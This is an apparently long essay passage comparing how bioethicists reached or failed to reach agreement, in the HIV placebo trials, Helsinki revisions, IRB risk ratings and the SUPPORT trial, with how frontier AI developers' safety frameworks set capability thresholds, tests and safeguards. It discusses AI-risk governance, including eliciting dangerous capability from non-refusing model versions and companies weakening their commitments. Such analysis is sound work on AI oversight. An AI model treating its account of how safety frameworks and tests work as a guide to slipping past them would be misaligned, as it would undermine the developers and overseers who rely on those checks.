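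With 94 people, a study like this would detect a true correlation of 0.3 about five times in six, but one of 0.2 only about half the time. The students' comparisons were also far less consistent than the method's inventor recommends, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. So the weights may have had a small influence that Page missed, but a large one is unlikely.

The students may still have reasoned from the principles. Page described the transfusion case as a conflict between beneficence and autonomy, and counted the parents' right to decide for their child as part of autonomy. A student who valued autonomy highly and accepted that description would tend to side with the parents. A student who valued it just as highly, but thought it protected only the patient's own choices, would not have that reason to side with them. If the group included both kinds of student, the weights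 they gave autonomy could show almost no correlation with their verdicts, even if they had all reasoned from it. Knowing how much someone values a principle helps little in predicting their decision unless we also know how they specify it.

### Where to look for disagreement

People who share a list of principles can still disagree about how to specify and balance them, so a test for real agreement should look at both. This also applies outside medicine. Suppose two companies that sell hiring software both endorse fairness and privacy. One specifies fairness as a duty to compare how often its software rejects people from different ethnic groups, which requires data on applicants' ethnicity. The other specifies privacy as a duty never to collect such data. The second company's rule forbids collecting the data that the first company's rule requires, and a reader could discover this conflict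 by comparing the rules.

Disagreement about balancing is harder to find, because it can remain after the companies have adopted the same rules. Suppose both promise to test their software for bias and to collect no more personal data than necessary. One decides that a better test justifies asking applicants about their ethnicity, and the other accepts a weaker test without asking. An outsider would need to know what each company decided when the two rules conflicted to find that difference.

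## Where bioethics agrees on principles and disagrees on rules

Bioethicists have argued publicly for decades about how to specify and balance principles, and four of their disputes are especially well documented. In each one, people who accepted the same principles reached opposite conclusions. Some disagreed about the facts, some specified or weighed a principle differently, and some had interests at stake, and usually several of these causes were present at once.

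### Placebos in the HIV trials

In 1994, researchers announced that the drug AZT could prevent about two-thirds of the HIV infections that babies catch from their mothers. In their trial, ACTG 076, women took AZT during pregnancy and labour, and their newborns took it for six weeks. About 8% of the babies became infected, compared with about 25% in the placebo group. The treatment soon became standard in rich countries, but poor countries could not afford it. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses, mostly in Africa, and many of these trials gave some of the women a placebo.

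Everyone in the dispute that followed could endorse all three Belmont principles, but they disagreed about what researchers owed the women in the control groups. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked 15 of the trials in the New England Journal of Medicine in September 1997. They held that researchers who know a treatment works must give it to the control group wherever the trial takes place, and they wanted the trials to compare a short course of AZT with a longer one. Angell (1997) took their side in an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in Third World Countries*.

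Harold Varmus and David Satcher ran the two US agencies that sponsored many of the trials, the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), they appealed to the Belmont principles by name. They agreed that it would be wrong to use poor people to test drugs meant only for rich countries. But they thought a control group could receive what the local health system provided, as long as the trial sought a treatment the local population could realistically get.

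Part of the dispute was factual. Suppose researchers had compared the two courses without a placebo, and 14% of babies caught HIV after the short course and 8% after the long one (these figures are invented). A health ministry would learn that the short course was worse, but not whether it was worth buying. The short course would have prevented almost half of the infections if 25% of babies at that site would have caught HIV without any drug, but hardly any if only 15% would have. Varmus and Satcher argued that a placebo group would give a definitive answer for the places where doctors would use the drug, and that nobody had shown the full treatment to be effective there. Lurie and Wolfe thought researchers already knew enough to do without a placebo. Other critics proposed using past infection rates at each site as the baseline.

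Better data on infection rates might have settled that question, but not the one about control groups. If researchers owe participants the best treatment known anywhere, a placebo is wrong even when it gives the fastest answer. If they only have to leave participants no worse off than outside the trial, a placebo is acceptable where nobody gets AZT anyway. These are two specifications of beneficence, and either can be consistent with the other principles. The parties also seem to have given different weights to the women in the trials and the larger number who might benefit later. Varmus and Satcher were also defending trials their own agencies had paid for, which is a reason to check their claims carefully but doesn't make them false.

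In early 1998, a trial in Thailand found that a short course of AZT cut transmission by about half, and the sponsors of similar trials stopped using placebos. The result gave Varmus and Satcher their clear answer and poor countries a cheaper treatment, but it did not narrow the disagreement over the rule. Lurie and Wolfe (1999), in *Letter in the Lancet Detailing Unethical Nevirapine (Viramune) Trials*, called another trial "deeply unethical" because its researchers kept enrolling women for 14 months after the Thai result without giving them HIV drugs during pregnancy.

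### Rewriting the Declaration of Helsinki

The World Medical Association, which represents doctors worldwide, has been trying to write an acceptable rule on placebos ever since. In every revision of its Declaration of Helsinki, it has kept the principle that participants' interests come before those of science. The table shows when each version lets researchers withhold a proven treatment, and whether it would have allowed the placebo groups in the HIV trials.

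| Version | When researchers may withhold a proven treatment | The HIV trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Never | Forbidden, if a treatment proven in rich countries counts as proven everywhere |
| Note added in 2002 | For compelling scientific reasons, *or* when the condition is minor and participants face no added risk of serious harm | Allowed, if the scientific reasons were compelling |
| 2008 | For compelling scientific reasons, *and* only if participants face no risk of serious harm | Forbidden |
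| 2013 and 2024 | For compelling scientific reasons, *and* only if participants face no additional risk of serious harm from missing the best treatment | Probably forbidden, but open to argument |

The 2000 text, printed with the later note in the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2004), is close to Lurie and Wolfe's position. The note moved a long way towards the other side because, with the word "or", a scientific reason could be enough even when the disease was serious, though researchers still had to obey the rest of the Declaration. In 2008, the association changed "or" to "and".

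The current wording is stricter than the note, but the word "additional" reopens the original argument. A critic of the HIV trials would say that babies in the placebo group faced an additional risk because they missed an effective treatment. A defender would reply that they would have missed it outside the trial too.

In 2024, doctors were still arguing about small changes to the Declaration of Helsinki's paragraph on placebos. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) records a meeting in São Paulo with people from ten Latin American countries. To protect participants, the drafters had proposed allowing placebos when no "safe and effective" treatment exists, rather than when no "proven" one does, so that researchers would not have to give a control group a proven but highly toxic drug. Members of the confederation of Latin American and Caribbean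 medical associations also wanted to protect participants, but they feared that researchers would misuse the new wording, and the drafters withdrew it.

Interests probably mattered more here than in the original dispute. Public Citizen attributes the changes after 2000 to pressure from the pharmaceutical industry, the NIH and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Public Citizen was a party to the dispute, but drug companies did have something to gain, because a trial usually needs fewer participants to show that a drug beats a placebo than to show that it is about as good as an existing drug. Regulators also have a scientific reason to want placebos. If a new antidepressant and an old one do equally well in a trial, both may have worked or neither may have, because many depressed patients improve on a placebo. An outsider therefore cannot tell which reason moved a company or agency just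 from its support for placebos.

#### The FDA drops the Declaration

The FDA often relies on trials that companies run abroad. For those run without its prior permission, it used to require researchers to follow ethical principles "acceptable to the world community" (Code of Federal Regulations, *Foreign clinical studies not conducted under an IND*, 2001). In practice this meant the 1989 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, or local law if that protected participants better. The FDA never adopted the later versions.

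In April 2008, the FDA stopped requiring compliance with the Declaration of Helsinki altogether. Its *Human Subject Protection* (2008) replaced the Declaration with "good clinical practice", an international standard for running trials that has more detail on monitoring and data quality. The FDA explained that the US government still supported the Declaration's principles but did not fully support the 2000 version, partly because its statements on placebos might be inconsistent with American law and policy.

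The FDA also objected that the World Medical Association could change the Declaration at any time. A regulator might reasonably worry about this even if it agreed with all of the current text. Public Citizen's *Letter Urging FDA Not to Undermine the Declaration of Helsinki* accused the FDA of a long campaign to weaken the Declaration's international standing. FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008) noted that the new regulation applied only to a minority of studies, so its practical effect may have been smaller than either side's language suggested.

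### How much risk is minimal?

The dispute over research on children is different because everyone involved works under one published definition. The National Commission's long argument about children led to federal regulations that most American committees follow. A committee may approve a study that offers a child no direct benefit only if the risk is minimal or, under further conditions, a "minor increase" over minimal. Minimal risk means the risk of harm or discomfort "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine examinations and tests. The regulations do not define a minor increase. According to *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, the rule-makers deliberately left each committee to judge how much risk was acceptable because they shared the Commission's commitment to local control.

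Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), asked committee chairs how they used this freedom. They telephoned 188 chairs in the summer of 2002, 84% of those eligible. Four in five had served on a committee for at least six years. The interviewers asked each chair to classify procedures that healthy 11-year-olds might undergo purely for research.

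The last column of the table gives the chance that two randomly chosen chairs would disagree about whether the risk was more than a minor increase, and therefore too high for a committee to approve. It is calculated from the published counts, excluding chairs who answered "don't know".

| Procedure | Minimal | Minor increase | More than a minor increase | Chance that two chairs disagree about the limit |
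|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% | 18% |
| Spinal tap with sedation | 3% | 12% | 82% | 27% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% | 33% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% | 41% |
| Weekly blood draws for six months | 15% | 51% | 32% | 44% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% | 47% |
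| Electromyography (a test of the muscles) | 9% | 44% | 41% | 49% |

On electromyography, any two chairs would have disagreed nearly half the time, only slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin. Almost all the chairs agreed on a single blood draw, and most agreed that a spinal tap was too risky.

Some of this disagreement was probably factual. Chairs may have differed, for example, over whether allergy tests frighten children or only make them itch. But the interviewers told them that the drug study had a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and no other adverse effects. Shah and colleagues point out that a child faces about the same risk of death on a single car trip across town in rush hour. Still, 59% of chairs put the study over the limit and 37% did not. Chairs may not have known how dangerous car trips are, so the disagreement could still be factual, but it would be about ordinary life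 rather than the research.

Other answers suggest that the chairs specified the rules differently. Slightly more chairs rated a spinal tap as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many than for healthy children. They may have taken "daily life" to mean the life of the children in the study, although most commentators think it should mean the life of a typical child. The chairs also disagreed about what counts as a direct benefit. Sixty per cent would count psychological counselling that was unnecessary for the research, and 10 per cent would count paying the child to take part, although the official guidebook said payment was not a benefit.

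Evidence about weights and interests is harder to find. Chairs aged 60 or over placed several procedures in lower risk categories than chairs under 50 did, which could mean that they gave more weight to research or that they had more experience with procedures such as spinal taps. Chairs of independent committees, which often review studies for a fee, were more likely to count payment as a benefit. Only 21 of the chairs came from such committees, though, so this is weak evidence.

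The survey's main limitation is that it covered chairs rather than whole committees. A chair with an unusual view may change it after talking to a paediatrician, and real proposals contain more detail than a telephone question. Discussion had brought the National Commission much closer to agreement than anyone expected. But discussion can increase agreement within each committee without reducing the differences between committees.

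A later study, led by Ezekiel Emanuel and David Wendler of the NIH, compared the regulations with the dangers children face in daily life. It found that everyday risks were well above those of experiments that committees routinely reject, according to California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees*. Emanuel and Wendler proposed alternatives to the daily-life standard, which the regulations still use.

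### Oxygen for premature babies

Very premature babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can blind them, and too little can damage their brains or kill them. In the early 2000s, American doctors generally kept the oxygen saturation of these babies' blood between 85% and 95%, without knowing which part of the range was best. Between 2004 and 2009, researchers enrolled about 1,300 babies in a trial called SUPPORT and randomly assigned them to a target range of either 85–89% or 91–95%.

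Everyone in this dispute agreed that parents should give informed consent and that doctors needed the answer to the study's question. Federal regulations require researchers to describe a study's "reasonably foreseeable risks". The model consent form for SUPPORT stated that because all the treatments were standard care, there was "no predictable increase in risk for your baby".

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), began looking into the trial after an email complaint in May 2011, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. In March 2013, OHRP found that the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had broken the rule on consent. In its letter, published by HHS, OHRP objected that the consent form did not describe the risks of blindness, brain damage and death, though it mentioned that a baby might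 benefit by avoiding eye surgery.

Bioethicists responded with two opposing letters in the New England Journal of Medicine. Wilfond, Magnus and colleagues (2013), in *The OHRP and SUPPORT*, urged the office to withdraw its finding, which they called a "substantive error" that would harm future research. Their 46 signatories included Beauchamp, the main drafter of the Belmont Report. Macklin, Shepherd and colleagues (2013), in *The OHRP and SUPPORT*, replied that the forms were "seriously inadequate". Their 45 signatories included Susan Reverby, a historian of the Tuskegee study. The two groups shared an education in the principles, but that was not enough to make them agree on a rule.

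The trial's results help explain the disagreement. About 20% of the babies in the low-oxygen group died before leaving hospital, compared with 16% in the high-oxygen group. Among the survivors, about 9% of the low-oxygen group developed severe eye disease, compared with 18% of the high-oxygen group. Suppose similar babies outside the trial, with oxygen levels across the whole range, had an 18% risk of death. Joining the trial would then have left a baby's average risk of death unchanged, because a coin toss between a 20% risk and a 16% risk averages 18%. But the result of the coin toss mattered a great deal to the individual baby, and parents might well have wanted to know about it.

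The factual dispute was about what researchers could have foreseen in 2004. According to Relias Media's *Controversy stimulates informed consent debate*, Norman Fost, a paediatrician who signed Wilfond's letter, argued that earlier studies had found no increase in deaths at these oxygen levels. In a second letter, OHRP (2013) largely accepted this, acknowledging that there was no clear recent evidence of a difference in deaths within the standard range. But it replied that many doctors still worried about low oxygen and that this worry was a core reason for the trial. The two sides were therefore quite close on the facts, but disagreed about whether a possibility that researchers are trying to rule out is a "reasonably foreseeable risk", which is a question of specification.

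They also used different baselines. OHRP did not think it was enough that both groups stayed within the range of standard care, because individual hospitals used only part of that range. Doctors at Tufts Medical Center normally kept babies' oxygen saturation between 88% and 94%. A Tufts baby in the trial had a better than one in four chance of being kept at 85–88%, which probably would not have happened outside the trial. As in the AZT argument, whether a study adds risk depends on what we compare it with.

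Some of the disagreement was about how much weight to give competing concerns. Wilfond and colleagues worried about the effect on future research, while Macklin and colleagues held that parents must be able to understand what they are agreeing to, however important the study is. John Lantos, another paediatrician who signed Wilfond's letter, later traced the controversy to two views of researchers who are also doctors. In his account, the researchers see themselves as committed above all to their patients' well-being, while their critics think the goals of the research will inevitably come first.

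Brian Darlow, who signed the letter asking for the finding to be withdrawn, also had an interest in the dispute because he ran a similar trial in New Zealand. That trial's consent form had warned parents that too little oxygen might increase the risk of death, and OHRP said that similar language in the Alabama form would probably have prevented most of its finding. Darlow may have thought that the warning was good practice but that the American regulations did not require it.

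The two camps partly agreed. Lois Shepherd, who helped organise Macklin's letter, observed in The Hastings Center's *Dozens of Bioethicists Air Views on SUPPORT Study Controversy* that Lantos and at least one other signatory of the rival letter had admitted that the forms left out things parents should have known. The camps could therefore agree on what a good form would contain and still disagree about whether this one broke the law.

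The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) suspended action against the university in June 2013 and promised guidance on which risks researchers should disclose when comparing two standard treatments. It held a public meeting that August and issued a draft in October 2014. When it closed the investigation in May 2025, its letter cited only that draft. Twelve years after the promise, researchers still had no final guidance.

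### One study, many committees

At least 23 committees reviewed SUPPORT. They started from the same model consent form, and the versions they approved differed in some details, such as the hospital's usual oxygen range. Public Citizen's *The New England Journal of Medicine Continues to Defend Unethical Clinical Trial* compared forms from more than 20 institutions and judged the problems to be even worse than OHRP had found. If it is right, the committees agreed closely on a mistake. Because they had all started from the same text, their agreement was weak evidence that the form was good.

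Other studies have found much less uniformity. Lee Green and colleagues (2006) tracked how the review committees of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs handled a study of how doctors use clinical guidelines. The study observed care without changing any treatment. One committee exempted it from review, 10 gave it a faster "expedited" review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The reviews took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months.

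All but one of these committees let the study go ahead, but they agreed far less on how to reach that decision. Their agreement is limited evidence of a shared standard, because a harmless study is an easy case, like the single blood draw. An equally large comparison using a study that divided opinion would be a better test.

*A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals*, by Larson, Bratts and colleagues, found that expedited reviews took 54.8 days on average, slightly longer than full reviews, which took 47.1. Committees differ in how they apply the rule that researchers must seek a child's agreement, or assent, as well as the parents' permission. *Institutional review board practices regarding assent in pediatric research* found that half of 188 committees had a set method for deciding which children were capable of assent, usually an age limit.

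Specification explains at least part of this variation. A committee that uses an age limit and one that relies on a doctor's judgment have turned the same principle into different rules. Factual differences between hospitals, such as their patients and staff, may explain some of the rest. Institutions also have an interest in avoiding blame, so a cautious one could demand a full review of harmless research. None of these studies measured how consistent a committee was with its own past decisions, so some of the differences may not reflect settled views.

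The US government dealt with the problem by reducing the number of committees that review each study. Since January 2020, most federally funded studies conducted at several American sites have had to use a single committee for all the sites. Using one committee saves time and prevents contradictory verdicts on the same study, but it doesn't show that the other committees would have agreed. Committee chairs still find the judgments difficult, and those surveyed at leading American medical schools and hospitals for *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) wanted more help weighing risks and benefits.

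### Rules that did converge

The same field has reached firm agreement on several rules, though it took a long time.

| Rule | How it spread |
|---|---|
| Participants must consent, and researchers must document it | Nuremberg Code (1947, consent only), Declaration of Helsinki (1964, normally in writing), international good clinical practice guideline (1996) |
| An independent committee must review a study before it starts | NIH's own research hospital (1953), studies funded by the US Public Health Service (1966), Declaration of Helsinki (1975), international good clinical practice guideline (1996) |
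| Researchers must register a trial publicly before enrolling anyone | Leading medical journals (2005), US law for many trials (2007), Declaration of Helsinki (2008) |

Consent took about half a century to go from the Nuremberg Code to a detailed international standard, and committee review took about four decades to reach that point from its start at the NIH. Trial registration spread within a few years, after leading journals refused to publish unregistered trials.

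The best evidence that this agreement is real comes from the FDA's break with the Declaration. The FDA could have dropped any of the Declaration's requirements for foreign studies, but it kept prior review by an independent committee and documented consent. Both the Declaration and the FDA's standard also allow researchers to begin without consent in some emergencies when the patient cannot give it. The two sides disagreed about placebos and had no need to please each other, so by Rawls's test their agreement on these requirements looks more like an overlapping consensus than a *modus vivendi*.

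Most of the rules that converged are procedural. They don't specify what a committee should decide or exactly what a participant must learn, so people can accept them without first agreeing about placebos or acceptable risk. A US national commission seems to have reached a similar conclusion when it studied research in developing countries. According to Public Citizen's *Letter Regarding Challenges Conducting Research in Developing Countries*, the commission wrote that when ethical principles compete, the only appropriate recourse is "a procedural solution". Public Citizen complained that this avoided the hard decisions. The complaint is partly fair, since a committee that follows the right procedure still has to choose, and the chairs in Shah's study chose very differently. But prior review does ensure that someone other than the researcher examines a study before it can harm anyone.

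Some of the agreement is about substance as well as procedure. Under an international guideline on the choice of control groups, which the FDA has adopted, a placebo is generally inappropriate when an available treatment would prevent death or irreversible harm among participants. The Declaration of Helsinki now forbids placebos in nearly the same cases. Neither document would support a trial that withheld insulin from American children with type 1 diabetes. The remaining dispute is mostly about milder harms and about what "available" means in a country that cannot afford the treatment.

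Bioethics reached agreement in words early, and agreement in rules mainly on procedures and on preventing the gravest harms. Committees agree well in their verdicts on very safe and very dangerous studies but poorly on those in between, where they most need a shared standard. Agreement in conduct is harder to assess because American institutions can lose federal money if they ignore the rules. They clearly do the work of prior review, as the 4,680 hours spent on one harmless study show, but this is not good evidence of what they would do without the requirement.

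## What frontier safety frameworks have in common

Like most of the rules that bioethicists came to share, frontier safety frameworks are largely procedures. In outline, a developer names abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, decides what level of each calls for action, tests its models, applies safeguards to any model that reaches that level, and makes particular people responsible for the decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes this as an "if-then" structure, in which a developer must have certain safeguards if its model has a certain ability.

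### One model, step by step

Before training a model that it expects to be much better at biology than its last one, a company might do what developers call threat modelling. Its staff ask biologists and security experts how somebody might use such a model to start an epidemic. Together they work out which steps stop most people today, such as growing a virus in a laboratory, and which of those steps a model could make easier.

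The staff then write down a capability threshold, for example that the model can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Setting the threshold before they know the results makes it harder to choose one that suits a launch date.

The company's staff test the model after training it. They might start with written questions and then compare how well novices do laboratory work with and without the model's help. They try to bring out the model's best performance, for instance by testing a version that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses may still have the knowledge to answer.

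Test results may not show whether a model's risk is high or low. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

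Suppose the company decides that its model has crossed the threshold. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for such policies, used a similar example and called for two protections. The company must reliably prevent users from getting help with weapons. It must also prevent thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who has them can run the model without the company's restrictions. If the company cannot prevent misuse, it should not let anyone, including its own staff, use the model. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the weights as well as it can and avoid developing more models with this ability until its security improves.

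Finally, an officer or committee has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The model has already crossed a threshold for what it can do, and the Frontier Model Forum treats this judgment as a second threshold, for how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.

### Twelve policies and nine elements

The latest edition of METR's comparison, from December 2025, checks twelve developers' policies for nine elements. METR first found these elements in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for them in nine newer ones. The first three policies contain every element by construction, so the last column of the table, calculated from METR's lists, covers only the nine newer policies.

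| Element | All 12 policies | 9 later policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment, such as restricting access | 12 | 9 |
| Accountability, through oversight inside or outside the company | 12 | 9 |
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | 6 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 | 6 |
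| Conditions for halting development | 8 | 5 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | 4 |

Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, also have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and NVIDIA five each, and Cohere four. So half of the companies share the whole structure.

METR names four outliers. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise the risks of particular uses rather than only catastrophes. Cohere's list of risks includes insecure code and illegal discrimination. xAI and Magic rely much more than most other companies on scores in standard tests.

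The companies agree more closely about some dangers than others. Every policy except Cohere's covers chemical or biological weapons, but only six name the automation of AI research. The Frontier Model Forum sees an emerging consensus on three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Its evidence is that each member's framework covers at least two of the three, but two frameworks could do that and have only one area in common.

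Deciding whether a policy contains an element takes judgment. METR's count of matches rose from 84 in its March 2025 edition to 89 in December, and three of the added matches were for Cohere and NVIDIA. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and found only one labelled version each for Cohere and NVIDIA. Either the companies changed the text without relabelling it, or METR read the same text differently. Zhu also describes all twelve frameworks as defining capability thresholds, while METR found them in only nine.

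The December edition is also partly out of date. It uses a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its commitment to pause, so the number of policies that include halting development might now be lower.

#### How much each company put into the elements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

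METR found accountability in all twelve policies, but Stelling and colleagues' scores for risk governance ranged from 7% to 49%. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, and Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Most of the companies described no comparable senior officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, against a demanding standard for such a young field, and a company may do more or less than it has written down.

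All twelve policies also include a plan for updating the policy. Zhu traced 710 commitments across successive versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, so the exact percentages are less reliable than if a team of people had done the coding. Still, a company can keep its promise to update its policy by weakening it, and METR's count would not change.

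### Why the frameworks look alike

METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea in 2023 and discussed it with several organisations. Its proposal consisted of limits on dangerous capabilities, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Anthropic published the first policy that September. In a document from a later revision, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would be a "prototype for other companies", and in 2026 it credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt "broadly similar frameworks".

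Governments took up the idea almost immediately. In October 2023, the UK government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* alongside a request that companies publish their safety policies. The paper described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to safeguards at each, and being ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place. The first footnote in Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, cited the UK paper, METR's proposal, and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

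Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, explain how they would avoid crossing them, and not develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They had therefore agreed on much of the outline before most of them wrote a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025.

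Not every signatory published the framework it had promised. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, showed none for six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu. A comparison of published frameworks therefore leaves out these companies, which may have agreed least.

Companies can also get help drafting their frameworks. G42 says it worked with METR and SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their study. G42 received the study's second-highest score for governance. A company that follows an adviser's advice will tend to do well on the adviser's criteria, so the score need not reflect favouritism. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives companies sample wording, drawn mainly from the European Union's code of practice and partly from METR's own comparison of frameworks. If a company uses that wording,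 METR will find the common elements in the company's framework when it next makes the comparison.

The Frontier Model Forum similarly reports a consensus among its members while giving them a shared vocabulary and a place to work out common methods. Borrowing also happens through legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American state bills that became law were the more modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

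### What the likeness is worth

This history makes the similarity among the frameworks much weaker evidence of consensus. If every pair of frameworks had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the twelve would count as about two independent frameworks under the formula applied earlier to AI principles documents. The Seoul commitments would also have led companies to write frameworks with similar outlines even if they disagreed about almost everything else.

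METR designed the procedure to appeal both to people who consider AI extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry. Both can promise to stop if a model proves able to help build a biological weapon, because the second group doesn't expect to have to stop for some time. This is a sensible way to reach an agreement, much like Sunstein's agreements on particulars, but it means a company's signature is poor evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

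The companies' omissions may be more informative. All nine later policies include deployment safeguards, accountability and a plan for updates, which a company can promise in quite general terms. Only five include conditions for halting development, and a halt could make a company lose its place in the market. Eight include security for model weights, which is also expensive, but a company has its own reasons to prevent theft of its most valuable product. Nine companies are too few to prove that they avoided expensive commitments, but they clearly did not copy everything.

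#### The cost of copying a procedure

A good reply to this scepticism is that copying a procedure demands more of a company than copying a statement of values. A company can endorse fairness without changing anything it does. If it adopts a safety framework and means to follow it, it has to employ people to run the tests, build safeguards, and perhaps hold back a product it could have sold. A company that expects these demands is likely to read what it is copying. METR hoped that adopting a policy would be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer would recognise danger and respond to it.

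Some companies have paid these costs. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It put the stronger protections into effect in May 2025 and later described their cost as reasonable. It reports that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Those companies may have been worried about lawsuits, but a shared statement of values would not have required them to introduce classifiers.

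The reply is weaker for companies that have not had to act. A company whose models are far below every threshold can adopt a strict framework with little immediate effect on its work, then rewrite it later. It can also choose wording that requires little. xAI's policy describes procedures that the company "may utilize", and Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Expensive requirements can also distort how a company applies its framework. GovAI reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because such requirements had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

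At least the companies with the whole structure therefore agree on more than words. They share a procedural rule, which is to test a model for certain dangerous abilities and not to release one that has them without adequate safeguards. Developers that follow this rule can still reach opposite verdicts, as research ethics committees can under the rule of prior review, because each developer chooses its own tests and its own standard for safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that frameworks differ in how often developers test and how much margin they leave below a threshold.

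Each company also writes its own thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds still differed substantially, even in which dangers they covered.

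## How developers set different thresholds for the same dangers

Developers may set different thresholds because they have worded the same idea differently, because nobody yet knows how to measure the relevant ability, or because they disagree about how bad a harm must be before they should act. Careful editing could resolve differences in wording, and better experiments could settle many questions of measurement, but developers might still disagree about how bad a harm must be.

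The table compares four documents: version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026), and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026). OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so its thresholds may change.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind |
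|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for new weapons | High and Critical | Three tiers, the top two matching High and Critical | One main threshold and one lower one, both also covering nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattack | None | High and Critical | Three tiers | One |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | A named risk with no tiers | One, marked "exploratory" |
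| Automated AI research | One, with two alternative tests | High and Critical | Part of "loss of control" | Two |

### What counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI uses two thresholds for serious harm. In its Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, the risks include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Those lower figures follow California's SB 53.

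Anthropic puts no figure on catastrophic risk. It uses the term for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to humanity's existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It chose this plain meaning over any legal definition to keep the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important, rather than on every legal duty. It is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where it means events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes severe harm from merely "significant" harm but does not put a number on either.

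Suppose a cyberattack shuts down hospital computers across a country, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion in damage. This would far exceed the thresholds in OpenAI's legal document but fall well below those in its Preparedness Framework, which require several times as many deaths or tens of times as much damage. The attack would almost certainly not be a catastrophe under Anthropic's definition, and nobody outside Google DeepMind could be sure whether it would be severe under Google DeepMind's.

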